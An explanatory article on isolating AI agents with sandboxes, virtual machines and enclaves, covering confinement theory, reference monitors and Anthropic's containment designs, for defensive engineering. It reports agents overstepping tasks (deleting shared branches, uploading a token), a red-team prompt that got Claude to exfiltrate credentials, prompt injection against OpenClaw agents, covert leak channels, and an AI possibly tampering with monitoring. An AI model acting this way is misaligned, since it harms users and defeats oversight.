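# Isolating AI components with sandboxes, virtual machines and hardware enclaves

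## What it means to contain an AI component

Containment means running a program so that it can reach only the files, network addresses and other resources it has been given, whatever it tries to do. Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the early 1970s. An AI component is any separately runnable part of an AI system, such as the server that runs a language model or the code that a model writes. Containing one is harder than containing ordinary software, which mostly does what its programmers wrote, because a language model picks its next step based on the text it receives, and some of that text comes from web pages and emails written by strangers. The limits therefore have to hold both when the component goes wrong by itself and when someone else's text causes it to act against its user.

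An isolation boundary is a limit that a component cannot cross because something outside its control enforces it. A prompt instruction telling an agent to leave the user's email alone is not an isolation boundary, because only the model enforces it.

### The parts of an agent

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In their running example, a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The agent loop, an ordinary program, assembles a prompt from the request, the chat history, stored notes about the user and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model server. The server returns text containing a request to call the weather tool. The loop parses the text, runs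 the tool, adds the result and sends everything to the model again. The model then outputs either a request to call the spreadsheet tool or a short script for the loop to run. The cycle stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches its maximum number of steps.

On a machine where nobody has set up any containment, the parts can typically reach the following.

| Part | What it does | What it can normally reach |
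|---|---|---|
| Model server | Turns a prompt into a reply | The model's weights, the graphics processor and its driver, every prompt that users send |
| Agent loop | Builds prompts, reads replies, carries out requested actions | Keys for the model server and the user's online accounts, chat history, stored notes, the right to start other programs |
| Tools | Search the web, edit files, send mail | The service each tool is for, and usually the user's files as well |
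| Generated code | Whatever the model wrote | Everything open to the account that runs it: home directory, saved keys, local network, internet |

The model itself only produces text. If it runs on a remote server, it can affect the user's machine only through the agent loop, so the loop is a natural place for checks. Those checks are not enough on their own, because the loop, the tools and the generated code usually run under the same account with the same rights. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type (open-source assistants that run on the user's own computer and install add-ons from a marketplace). All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one shared prompt and controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. The security instructions that such agents keep in text files only guide the model, and later text can override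 them. The sample is small and excludes coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues regard as more tightly controlled.

### Processes, kernels and virtual machines

A process is a running program with its own private memory. The agent loop is one process, and a script that the loop starts is another. Both run on top of the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. A program that needs a file, a network connection or more memory must request it from the kernel through a system call. Krzyzanowski (2020) explains in *Application Sandboxing* that a program can compute on its own but must use system calls to interact with its surroundings. For example, a generated script can multiply matrices without the kernel's help, but it needs that help to read a password file or contact a server.

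A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can reach, and many sandboxes do this by restricting which system calls the kernel will accept. Without a sandbox, the kernel mostly checks whether the user's account may open a file, not whether the program needs to open it. A weather script running under that account can therefore read the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers.

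A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. If an agent inside a virtual machine takes complete control of its kernel, that kernel holds nobody else's files, and the agent still has to get past the hypervisor to escape.

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a sandbox or virtual machine is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its boundary to hold. For a script in a process sandbox, the TCB includes the processor, the entire host kernel and the program that set up the sandbox. For an agent in a virtual machine, it includes the hypervisor but not the agent's own kernel. The attack surface is the set of interfaces through which code inside the boundary can send input to code outside it, such as system calls, simulated devices and shared folders. On model servers, these interfaces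 include the driver for the graphics processor. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) notes that such drivers have a very complicated attack surface and need low-level access to the hardware, so bugs in them are both more likely and more serious.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Even if a sandbox limits a component to the files it needs, the component can still misuse those files. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service that someone else wrote. If the service does its work badly, the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence, but there will generally be no sign if it leaks the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this leak the confinement problem. With an AI agent, the customer is the user, the service is the agent or one of its tools,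 and the "owner" may be anyone who gets instructions into the text that the agent reads.

His list of possible leaks starts with the direct ones. The service can store the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send a message. Other leaks are less obvious. The owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, so the service can encode a few bits in the amount. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. On those systems, the service can open and close a file while the owner repeatedly tests whether it is free. Each test yields one bit, and the service can send a stream of bits by using two more files as clocks. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, so that a program running at the same time can read the message from the slowdown.

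Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak information into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill for its use, and covert channels, which were never meant to carry information. He then looked for rules that would close them. A program that keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program cannot leak, but he dismissed this "total isolation" as impractical because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies the objection to AI, arguing that a machine denied all information about the real world cannot help with any real problem.

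His workable rules are looser:

- *Transitivity*: any program that a confined program calls must either be trusted or run confined too.
- *Masking*: the caller determines what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer can compute the bill from published prices, for instance.
- *Enforcement*: the operating system makes the program's behaviour match, if need be by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads.

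Transitivity is the rule agent builders are most likely to break. If an agent in a tight sandbox is allowed to call a helper tool outside it, the agent can reach everything the tool can reach. Pirch and colleagues list this as one way a sandbox stops offering complete protection.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends Lampson's setting from fixed programs to AI agents that learn and act strategically, attributes to him the suspicion that guaranteed confinement may be routinely impossible in even moderately complicated systems. Lampson's original paper seems somewhat more optimistic. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in such a system, but he thought his confinement rules might be feasible, and where full enforcement was impractical he suggested capping how many bits a covert channel can carry. The extension to agents still looks right,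 because a capable agent might work out a way to leak information as it runs, whereas a fixed program leaks by a scheme its programmer built in beforehand.

### The reference monitor

Lampson's rules depend on an operating system that the customer can trust. A year earlier, a panel advising the US Air Force had proposed a way to justify that trust. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumes that one of those people is hostile and can write and run any program he likes, which is close to the position of an agent that writes its own code. As a defence, it proposes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The study sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

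1. It must be tamper-proof, or an attacker simply changes the rules.
2. It must always be invoked. If some program may skip the check, that program has become part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two demands itself.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two demands hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware's memory check kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, but it fell short of a reference monitor because it was not always invoked. Programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check switched off. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse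 completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

The same three questions are enough to judge most claims about agent security. A permission check inside the agent loop fails the first if the agent can edit the loop's files. A filter on the file-reading tool fails the second if the agent can also run shell commands, because those can read files without going through the filter. The usual fix is to move the check into a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox that examines the component's requests, holds its credentials and logs its actions. The third question is the hardest to satisfy. A mainstream kernel today has tens of millions of lines of code, so a sandbox that depends on one falls further short of Anderson's standard than the Honeywell did.

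### Two directions of protection

The measures described so far protect the world from the component. Protecting the component from the machine it runs on requires different mechanisms. Lampson noted that a service may be proprietary or hold private data, and so need protection from the customer, but he set the problem aside. In AI, the typical case is a company that loads its model's weights (the numbers that training produced) onto a rented server and worries that the server's operator will copy them. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the operator controls the sandbox. An enclave helps because it is a hardware-protected execution environment whose memory the host cannot read or alter.

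A sandbox protects the host from an untrusted component, while an enclave protects a component from an untrusted host. The host's operating system is therefore part of a sandbox's trusted computing base (TCB) but not an enclave's. People easily confuse the two because both are described as "isolated" and "secure", and the mistake is serious. An agent in an enclave that has the user's mail password and an open network connection can still send the mailbox to a stranger, and the operator can no longer inspect the agent's memory to see what it is doing. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code an enclave started with, does not prevent this, because an agent running the right code can still read malicious instructions on a web page later.

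*Guillotine* (2025), a hypervisor design for hostile models, makes a related distinction between the theft of model weights and the more general problem of sandboxing a malicious AI. Earlier work by Nevo and colleagues had defined five security levels for protecting against weight theft. Weights need isolation in both directions. A dishonest host can copy them out of memory, which an enclave is meant to prevent, and code running next to the model can send them out over the network, which a sandbox is meant to prevent.

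### From the AI box to product engineering

The first people to apply these ideas to AI had a superintelligent machine in mind. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol that might delay harm while people benefited from the machine. In the later essay *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy called secure long-term confinement unlikely and hoped only to delay harm. His example of a covert channel is an AI that signals in Morse code with its processor's cooling fan. Babcock and colleagues brought the subject closer to ordinary security work. They too saw containment as a temporary tool, one that lets researchers test a system before they know whether it is safe. They sorted measures by what developers would tolerate, from heavy containment, which might allow a machine only a few yes/no answers, to light containment with virtual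 machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Every major product of this last kind that they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, so they recommended layering dissimilar mechanisms so that one bug would not open the whole system. They considered disconnecting the network insufficient, because an AI could still falsify its tests or tamper with the monitoring.

By 2026, engineers were routinely containing AI agents in products that millions of people could install. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two ways to limit the damage an agent can do: have a person supervise its actions, or restrict what it can do. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at first relied on supervision and asked the user before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of the requests were presumably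 harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic thinks people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. The company then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. InfoQ (2026) reports that the sandbox lets the agent write inside the project's folder and blocks the network by default, and that by Anthropic's count it cut permission prompts by 84%. In the 2017 scheme this is light containment, which Babcock and colleagues thought unlikely to hold a superintelligence.

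## Deciding what the component may reach

A sandbox enforces whatever limits someone sets, including bad ones. An isolation policy is the written list of those limits: which files a component may read or change, which network addresses it may contact, which credentials and devices it may use, and how long it may run. The policy should come before the choice of technology, because otherwise a product's defaults become the policy. Claude Code's shell sandbox, for example, tightly limits where commands can write, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it lets them read nearly every file on the computer by default, including saved credentials. That default may suit a machine that holds no secrets, but most developers' machines hold some.

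A good policy follows the principle of least privilege, giving each component only the rights its task needs. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather tool, which should not need access to private email. The policy also has to remove most of a program's ambient authority, which is the engineers' term for the rights it gets merely from its user's account.

### Assets and sources of harm

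Deciding what a component may reach starts with a list of assets. For a coding agent on a laptop, these are the source code, the developer's other files, the saved credentials, and the shared systems those credentials open, such as a production database. It helps to consider read and write access separately. A private key is dangerous if someone reads it, while a shell startup file is usually harmless to read but dangerous to change, because the user's next terminal session will run whatever it contains.

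In its May 2026 account, Anthropic sorts the possible harm to these assets by source. Users may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or because they don't understand a command. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. An outsider may attack by planting instructions in a web page or file, or by breaking into the software around the model.

A model can cause harm without being hostile. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's incident log in which an agent that was trying to help misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared code server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, or attempted to change the structure of a production database.

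The kernel or hypervisor checks a request regardless of why it was made, so one boundary can protect against a careless user, a model that oversteps its task and an attacker's instructions. The builder doesn't have to predict which of them will cause trouble. For example, if an access token never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can send it out.

A boundary restrains a user only if someone else controls its settings, so a company worried about its own staff has to lock the policy centrally. No boundary prevents harm done with access that the policy grants, so an agent allowed to edit source code can still put a security hole in it.

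### Why the limits belong outside the model

The main alternatives are to ask a person about each action or to trust a model to judge it. The approval rate of about 93% mentioned earlier already suggested that asking people works poorly, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. It also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

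The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a real developer would. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, a classifier model that reviews each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the drop over a session fits the idea that people stop reading.

Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments therefore describes the classifier as a control on individual actions rather than an isolation boundary.

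In a red-team exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prepared prompt that included a request to send out saved credentials among routine instructions. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude carried out the harmful request 24 times. Because the test used only one prompt, it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. But the model's defences rely heavily on what the user seems to want, and here the instruction came from the user. File limits that hid the credentials, or network limits that blocked the transfer, would have stopped the attack regardless of who gave the instruction.

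In an independent study, Pirch and colleagues tried five attacks on the agents' own files and settings and on credentials stored on the machine. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which runs without a sandbox by default, but failed against Nanobot, a smaller agent, with its optional sandbox switched on. The same five attacks also failed against OpenClaw when the team replaced the original model with GPT-5.5, although the team had not adapted its prompts to the new model. Five of the study's other eleven attacks still worked with GPT-5.5.

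The 84% cut in permission prompts is weaker evidence than it may look. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports it from the company's internal usage, and it measures how often users were interrupted, not how many attacks were stopped. Claude Code's shell sandbox is also off unless the user turns it on.

### Three arrangements compared

Anthropic built a different kind of containment for each of its three main agent products. The table compares the original designs.

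| Arrangement | What a failure exposes | Cost in speed | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side container (claude.ai) | The session's temporary files; if the container itself fails, the company's servers and other customers | Starting a container | Nothing |
| Sandbox on a developer's machine (Claude Code) | The project folder for writing, and most of the disk for reading unless the user denies it | Very little | Judging shell commands |
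| Local virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The folders that the user shares with it | Booting a full virtual machine | Choosing the folders |

The claude.ai container can do the least damage but also the least work. It cannot access the user's disk, and its files disappear when the session ends. The risk is mainly to the operator and its other customers, so most of the preparation before launch was conventional security work, such as configuring networks and making internal services authenticate to each other.

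A coding agent would be much less useful under those limits because it needs the developer's real files and tools, so Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. Anthropic justifies relying on the user by pointing out that developers can read shell commands and know what a deletion does. That is true, but the experiment with the paid testers suggests that lack of attention is a bigger problem than lack of knowledge.

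Cowork does general office work for people who mostly can't read shell commands, so its developer wanted a boundary that never depends on users judging those commands. Its virtual machine can access only a settings folder and the folders the user has shared. Credentials stay in the host's password store. The user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-write without deletion suits an agent that sorts documents, though the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it. The virtual machine also takes time to start, and a company's security software cannot inspect what happens inside it.

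Anthropic reports that the mature components held up in all three products. Its most consequential incident involved a proxy the company had written itself, and data left through an approved domain. A policy that needs a lot of custom enforcement code is therefore riskier than one that standard tools can enforce.

### Placing the agent loop

The agent loop can run inside the boundary with the code it executes, or outside the boundary. Cowork has tried both. At launch, its loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant it an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that persuasive injected text or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command unsandboxed.

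Cowork originally ran the agent's loop inside the virtual machine, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the application didn't work. The company moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. The agent could then still answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine failed. The company also moved local tool servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) onto the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it updated, and some needed to connect to databases on the host.

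Anthropic calls the move's effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but it seems to understate the effect on everything else. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that, after the move, the loop itself read and wrote files and fetched web pages on the host, under a permission system inside the application. This improved reliability but enlarged the trusted computing base, so a bug in the permission system could expose files that the hypervisor had previously kept out of reach.

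The company's hosted agent service went through a similar change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts that its engineers first put the loop, the session's log and the generated code in one container. If the container crashed, the session was lost, and every session had to wait for a container even if it never ran any code. The generated code also shared the container with credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. Moving the loop out of the container cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60%. The engineers moved the credentials to a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy fetches them when a tool needs them, so even the loop never receives them.

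Cowork has since changed again and now runs in the cloud by default. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the loop and the code sharing one temporary sandbox. The split design remains only in existing desktop deployments. The loop is back inside the sandbox, as it was at launch, but the new sandbox sends all its traffic through an outside proxy that it cannot reconfigure. The tokens it holds expire within hours, and tokens for the user's connected services never enter it.

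Credentials and checks belong outside the sandbox wherever the agent loop runs, and their position matters more than the loop's. A loop inside the sandbox is easier to contain and suits agents that run third-party add-ons. A loop outside can survive a crash and start before the sandbox is ready, but every tool it runs directly then needs its own limit.

### A worked policy for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program. The program is a small Python project on a Git server (Git tracks versions of code), and its tests use a database of made-up invoices that runs inside the sandbox. The agent has to read the code, change it, run the tests and submit the fix to a colleague for review. The policy allows the access each step needs and denies the rest. The loop and the supervisor run outside the sandbox.

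| Kind | Resource | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Source code and tests, in a fresh copy | Write | The fix and a new test go here |
| Files | Git hooks and settings, editor settings, the agent's own settings | Read | Other programs act on these files later, outside the sandbox |
| Files | Instructions for the build server | Read | The build server would run any change with its own credentials |
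| Files | Python, system libraries, installed packages | Read | The tests need them, but fixing the bug does not require changing them |
| Files | Temporary folder | Write | Tests create scratch files, which the supervisor deletes afterwards |
| Files | The rest of the home directory, including SSH keys and other projects | Denied | No step needs them |
| Network | The project's Git repository | Write, to one branch, through the supervisor | A colleague reviews the branch before merging it |
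| Network | Public package index | Denied | The sandbox starts with the required packages installed |
| Network | All other addresses, including the office network | Denied | Stolen data needs somewhere to go |
| Credentials | Test database password | Read | It opens only made-up data |
| Credentials | Git access token | Denied | The supervisor adds it to pushes that pass its check |
| Credentials | Production and cloud keys | Denied | The bug can be reproduced without live data |
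| Devices | Control socket of Docker, a program that manages containers | Denied | Access to it effectively gives control of the host |
| Devices | Graphics processor, camera, microphone, clipboard | Denied | The tests use none of them |
| Time | 10 minutes per command, 60 minutes per session | Read | The agent may plan around the limits, but only the supervisor can change them |

The read-only rows inside the project are the easiest to overlook. A Git hook is a script that Git runs automatically, for example when someone commits a change. If the agent can write one, the developer's next commit runs the agent's code with the developer's full rights. Claude Code's shell sandbox denies writes to these files by default, and Anthropic notes that a rule allowing writes to the whole folder does not override this.

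The Git rows follow a design that Anthropic uses in the web version of Claude Code. The Git program in the sandbox holds only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks that a push goes to the configured branch, then attaches the real token.

File and network limits depend on each other. If the agent can read SSH keys, an open network lets it send them out. If it can write anywhere, it can plant a script that runs outside the sandbox with the network access the agent lacks.

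A correct table can still fail when it covers only part of the agent. Claude Code's shell sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to the agent's built-in file tools or its tool servers. If a team denies the sandbox access to SSH keys, the file-reading tool can still open them unless a separate permission rule forbids it. A team that tests only with a shell command will see an error and may conclude that the keys are safe. Running the whole agent process inside a container or virtual machine closes this gap.

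The sandbox can also fail to start. If a program it requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. This failure is easy to miss because the commands still succeed. Anthropic offers a setting that makes Claude Code exit instead, and anyone relying on the sandbox to enforce an important policy should use it.

The table omits the model server because the sandboxed code never contacts it. The loop sends the files it reads to that server, and Anthropic points out that isolation does not change this. A company that cannot let its source code leave its premises needs a model that runs on its own machines.

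### When the needs are not known in advance

The table is short because the task is simple. One objection is that nobody can list in advance what an agent will need when its main attraction is finding steps the user did not foresee. Anthropic raises a practical version of this objection, calling sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because every new capability needs configuring. For example, its documentation says that Docker does not work inside the shell sandbox and that most database clients cannot reach even an approved server from there. Users can exempt such a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access.

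One reply is to start with access closed and widen it on request. Suppose the invoicing fix needs a package that the sandbox lacks. The download fails with an error that names the blocked address, the agent asks for access, and the supervisor opens that address for that command. Claude Code has something close to this in auto mode, where a command can include a list of extra addresses for the classifier to review. Approval lasts only as long as the command runs. An unforeseen need then leads to one failed attempt, provided the error makes clear what the sandbox blocked.

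Widening access on request brings back approval prompts, which people tend to click through. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole language interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

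Requests therefore need to be rare and specific, and the access they grant should expire. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, against 3% of permission prompts, which is some evidence that people can handle requests of this kind. But people also object to plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so the comparison is only suggestive.

With a disposable copy of the workspace, nobody has to predict which source files the fix will touch. The agent may change anything in the copy, a person reviews the differences, and the supervisor deletes the rest. The copy must not share data with the original, as a Git worktree (a second working folder attached to the same repository) does. Claude Code's sandbox has to allow writes to a worktree's shared data so that commits work.

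The review should include files the agent created as well as those it changed. On Linux, the tool that sandboxes the whole agent sets its list of protected files at launch, so it does not protect the hooks of a repository the agent creates later. Anthropic advises checking for such additions after unattended runs.

Deleting a copy cannot undo the leak of a key, so this approach justifies generous write access but not generous access to secrets or the network. Some tasks still need broad network access. An agent that compares suppliers on the open web cannot work from a short list of addresses, and asking for approval of every site would soon cause the fatigue described above. For that agent, the policy has to strictly limit what enters the sandbox. If the sandbox holds no private files or credentials, an attacker who takes over the agent has little to steal.

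## Why separate modules and packages do not isolate

In most mainstream languages, dividing a program into packages does not enforce an isolation policy. If a team puts an agent's tools in one package and its password handling in another, the tools can still reach the passwords.

A module is a file of code with its own set of names, and a package is a bundle of modules that people install together. Both prevent accidents. Two modules can each define a function called `load` without a clash, and a programmer can rewrite one module's internal code without breaking the others. But neither removes any permissions from the code it contains.

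Many languages also let programmers mark a field (a variable stored inside an object) as private. If a field's name starts with two underscores, Python only renames the field. Imperial College London's Python teaching page *Advanced Lesson 2* gives the new name, which any code can use to read the field. JavaScript enforces its private fields, which start with `#`, but an enforced private field protects one object's data and doesn't limit which files the code can open.

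### One process, one set of rights

Suppose the invoicing program from the worked policy imports a small package called `tidytext` to wrap long lines.

```python
import tidytext
print(tidytext.wrap("Consulting, March, 12 hours", 15))
```

The package's author could have written this:

```python
# inside the tidytext package
import pathlib, socket, textwrap

def wrap(text, width):
    notes = (pathlib.Path.home() / "notes.txt").read_text()
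    link = socket.create_connection(("example.com", 80))
    return textwrap.fill(text, width)
```

If the file exists and the network is open, the program prints a correctly wrapped line. Nothing in the output shows that the package also read the user's notes and connected to a stranger's server.

The system call that opens `notes.txt` doesn't include the name of the module that made it, so the kernel cannot apply one rule to the formatter and another to the main program, and both have the same ambient authority.

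Modules and packages loaded into the same process share memory. In Python, one module can replace a function in another while the program runs, and later calls through that module go to the replacement. Testing tools do this routinely. A permission check written as a Python function therefore fails Anderson's first requirement, that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, if untrusted code runs in the same process. Python runs a package's top-level code on import, so a hostile package can tamper with the check before the program calls any of its functions.

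Node.js is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its *Security* policy lists every dependency that a user installs from npm, the public package registry, as trusted. That code gets all the rights of the user's account, and the maintainers do not count a malicious package as a vulnerability in Node.js.

*Node's Security Problem*, published by the competing runtime Deno, argues that a linter, which checks code for style and mistakes, should not control the whole computer. It cites an attack through `ua-parser-js`, a package with about 7 million weekly downloads. Deno has a better default, denying file and network access until the user grants it. But a grant normally covers the whole program, so if an invoicing program may contact the office server, its text formatter may too.

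Agents add to the problem because users extend them with code from strangers. Pirch and colleagues report marketplaces with more than a million skills, which are written instructions that can come with programs. They cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

A tool's name also does not guarantee which program will run. If a skill registers its own program under a trusted tool's name, the agent loop runs that program with the trusted tool's rights. Pirch and colleagues recommend a tool list that skills cannot change, a record of each tool's origin and a check on the arguments of every call. NemoClaw, which runs a whole agent inside a sandbox, still allowed such substitutions. The sandbox limits the damage a substitute can do, but it doesn't show the user which tool ran.

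### Java's Security Manager

Several languages have tried to add the missing limits inside the runtime, the program that executes their code. One of the longest attempts was Java's Security Manager, which dates from the first version of Java and restricted applets, small programs that a browser downloaded from web pages. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, explains why this was feasible at first. Java had only eight core packages, so their code could check with the Security Manager before every sensitive operation. The rule was also simple: only local code, not applets, could use files and the network.

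Java 1.2 replaced that rule with least privilege. Users granted each piece of code specific permissions, and the Security Manager approved an operation only if all the code in the chain of calls leading to it held the required permission. Suppose a plug-in with no file access calls a trusted library, which then opens a file. If the runtime checked only the library, the plug-in could use the library's permissions to reach the file. Security engineers call this weakness the confused deputy, and checking the whole chain prevents it.

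The same check also blocked harmless operations. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of an application that is not allowed to read files but calls Java's time library. The library has to read Java's own time-zone file, so it must assert its own stronger permission for that step. By 2024, more than 1,200 methods had to raise their privileges this way, and more than 1,000 had to check for permission.

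Anderson's third requirement was a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. Here the mechanism was spread across the whole library, and a single forgotten check or overly generous privilege could let hostile code escape. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods for such mistakes. Some permissions also allowed a series of individually safe steps whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission. The feature accumulated about 4,000 tests, some of which check that specific past escapes no longer work.

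Application developers had trouble with it too. They could not restrict just one thing, such as reading files outside a certain folder, without listing every other permission their program needed. Java left the feature off by default because the checks were slow. According to Mullan and Buckley, most of the few applications that turned it on granted all permissions to their code.

JDK 24, the March 2025 release of Java's development kit, permanently disabled the Security Manager. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, Java now exits with an error if someone tries to enable it at startup. Exiting is safer than continuing without protection, which Claude Code does by default when its sandbox cannot start. However, a library that checks permissions only when a Security Manager is active will now silently skip those checks.

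The maintainers had an interest in dropping the Security Manager because it took a lot of work to maintain, and low adoption does not prove that a boundary is weak. But some of their objections would apply even if every developer had used it. For example, it cannot stop attacks that exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed and leaves measurable traces. Mullan and Buckley now recommend sandboxing Java from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system mechanisms.

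### Node's vm module and permission flags

Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the `vm` module is not a security mechanism and that nobody should use it for untrusted code. The module can easily be mistaken for a sandbox because it runs code with its own set of global variables and has an option to stop the code after a set number of milliseconds. In one example from the documentation, the variable `x` equals 1 in the main program and 2 in a new context. After code in the context adds 40, `x` is 42 there and still 1 outside.

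The example shows only that the names do not collide. Both contexts share one process, and an object the main program passes in may hold references to functions the developer never meant to share. A developer who blocks one such path may miss others. When the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws became public, the Node.js project (2018) pointed out that the runtime does not isolate pieces of code running inside it from one another. Untrusted code running in Node.js could already do worse things than exploit the new flaws.

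Current versions of Node also have a permission model. The `--permission` flag restricts a process's use of files, the network and other programs until the user grants access. Node.js' *Permissions* calls this a "seat belt" for trusted code and states that malicious code can bypass it. In one documented gap, symbolic links (entries that point to files elsewhere) can lead out of a permitted folder. Dropping a permission also does not close files that are already open. A restricted process can interfere with other Node processes under the same account, so the maintainers recommend separate accounts or operating-system isolation.

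The permission model is still useful for writing a policy. In audit mode, Node reports each access that the rules would have refused but lets the program continue. These reports provide a draft list of what the program needs. Someone should review the list before adopting it, because a hostile package's accesses would look like ordinary needs.

### Model files that run code

A program can also run foreign code by loading what looks like data. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file, and machine-learning developers have long used it to share model weights. The Python *pickle* documentation warns that loading a malicious file can run arbitrary code.

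Pickle is designed to restore a very wide range of Python objects, and rebuilding some of them requires a function call. The file contains the names of these functions and of the modules they belong to. The loader imports each module if necessary, finds the function and calls it with values from the file, so whoever wrote the file chooses which functions run. The file does not need to contain any code, because Python's standard library already has functions that open files and start programs.

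On a model server, code executed while loading a model file runs in a process that can read users' prompts and perhaps access keys. The model may work perfectly afterwards, so a successful load doesn't show that the file was safe.

Python's documentation suggests signing files to detect tampering. A valid signature shows that the file came from someone who holds the key, but that person could still be dishonest. Developers can also restrict which functions the loader accepts. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has restricted its loader by default since version 2.6.

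A format that cannot name functions is a stronger fix. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for model weights, stores descriptions of the arrays, followed by their raw numbers. If a model exists only as a pickle file, a team can convert it in a disposable sandbox without network access or credentials, then copy out only the converted weights. The code that reads the new format can still contain bugs. Changing the format also doesn't help if the server then runs Python files that came with the model, as some models require.

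### Object capabilities

The Security Manager and Node's permission flags both let code share a powerful process, then try to intercept each dangerous action. The object-capability approach starts code with no access and gives it specific capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and grant the right to use it. An object-capability language has no global function such as `open` that turns a file name into access, so code can use a file only if other code passes it a reference to that file.

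In such a language, `wrap(text, width)` receives a string and a number, so it can return text but cannot open anything. If the formatter needs a dictionary to hyphenate words, the caller opens the dictionary for reading and passes it as a third argument. A reviewer can then tell from the call what the package can reach. This also reduces the confused-deputy problem, because a library that receives an open file uses the caller's right to that file instead of using its own rights to open a file by name.

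Modules can isolate code within a program only if two conditions hold. First, code must not be able to make up references to objects, which requires a memory-safe language (one that prevents programs from reading or writing arbitrary memory). Many Python packages include compiled C code, which can break this rule for the whole process. Second, code must not be able to reach powerful objects through harmless ones. Ordinary Python fails here because code can inspect an object and follow its references into the interpreter's internals. Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language, addresses this by freezing the shared built-in objects and giving each piece of code only selected global variables.

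Capabilities can limit what each package in a process may access, but the packages still share a language engine, memory and processor time. An endless loop in a formatting package can freeze the invoicing program that uses it, and a bug in the engine can expose everything in the process. Capabilities are a good way to limit ordinary packages, but code that is likely to be hostile needs a second boundary around the process.

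### Software fault isolation

Most compiled code is not memory-safe, so it needs a different mechanism. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes how to give untrusted code its own region of memory within a larger process. A tool rewrites the code so that its writes and jumps cannot leave that region. The method works on machine code, so it doesn't depend on the programming language.

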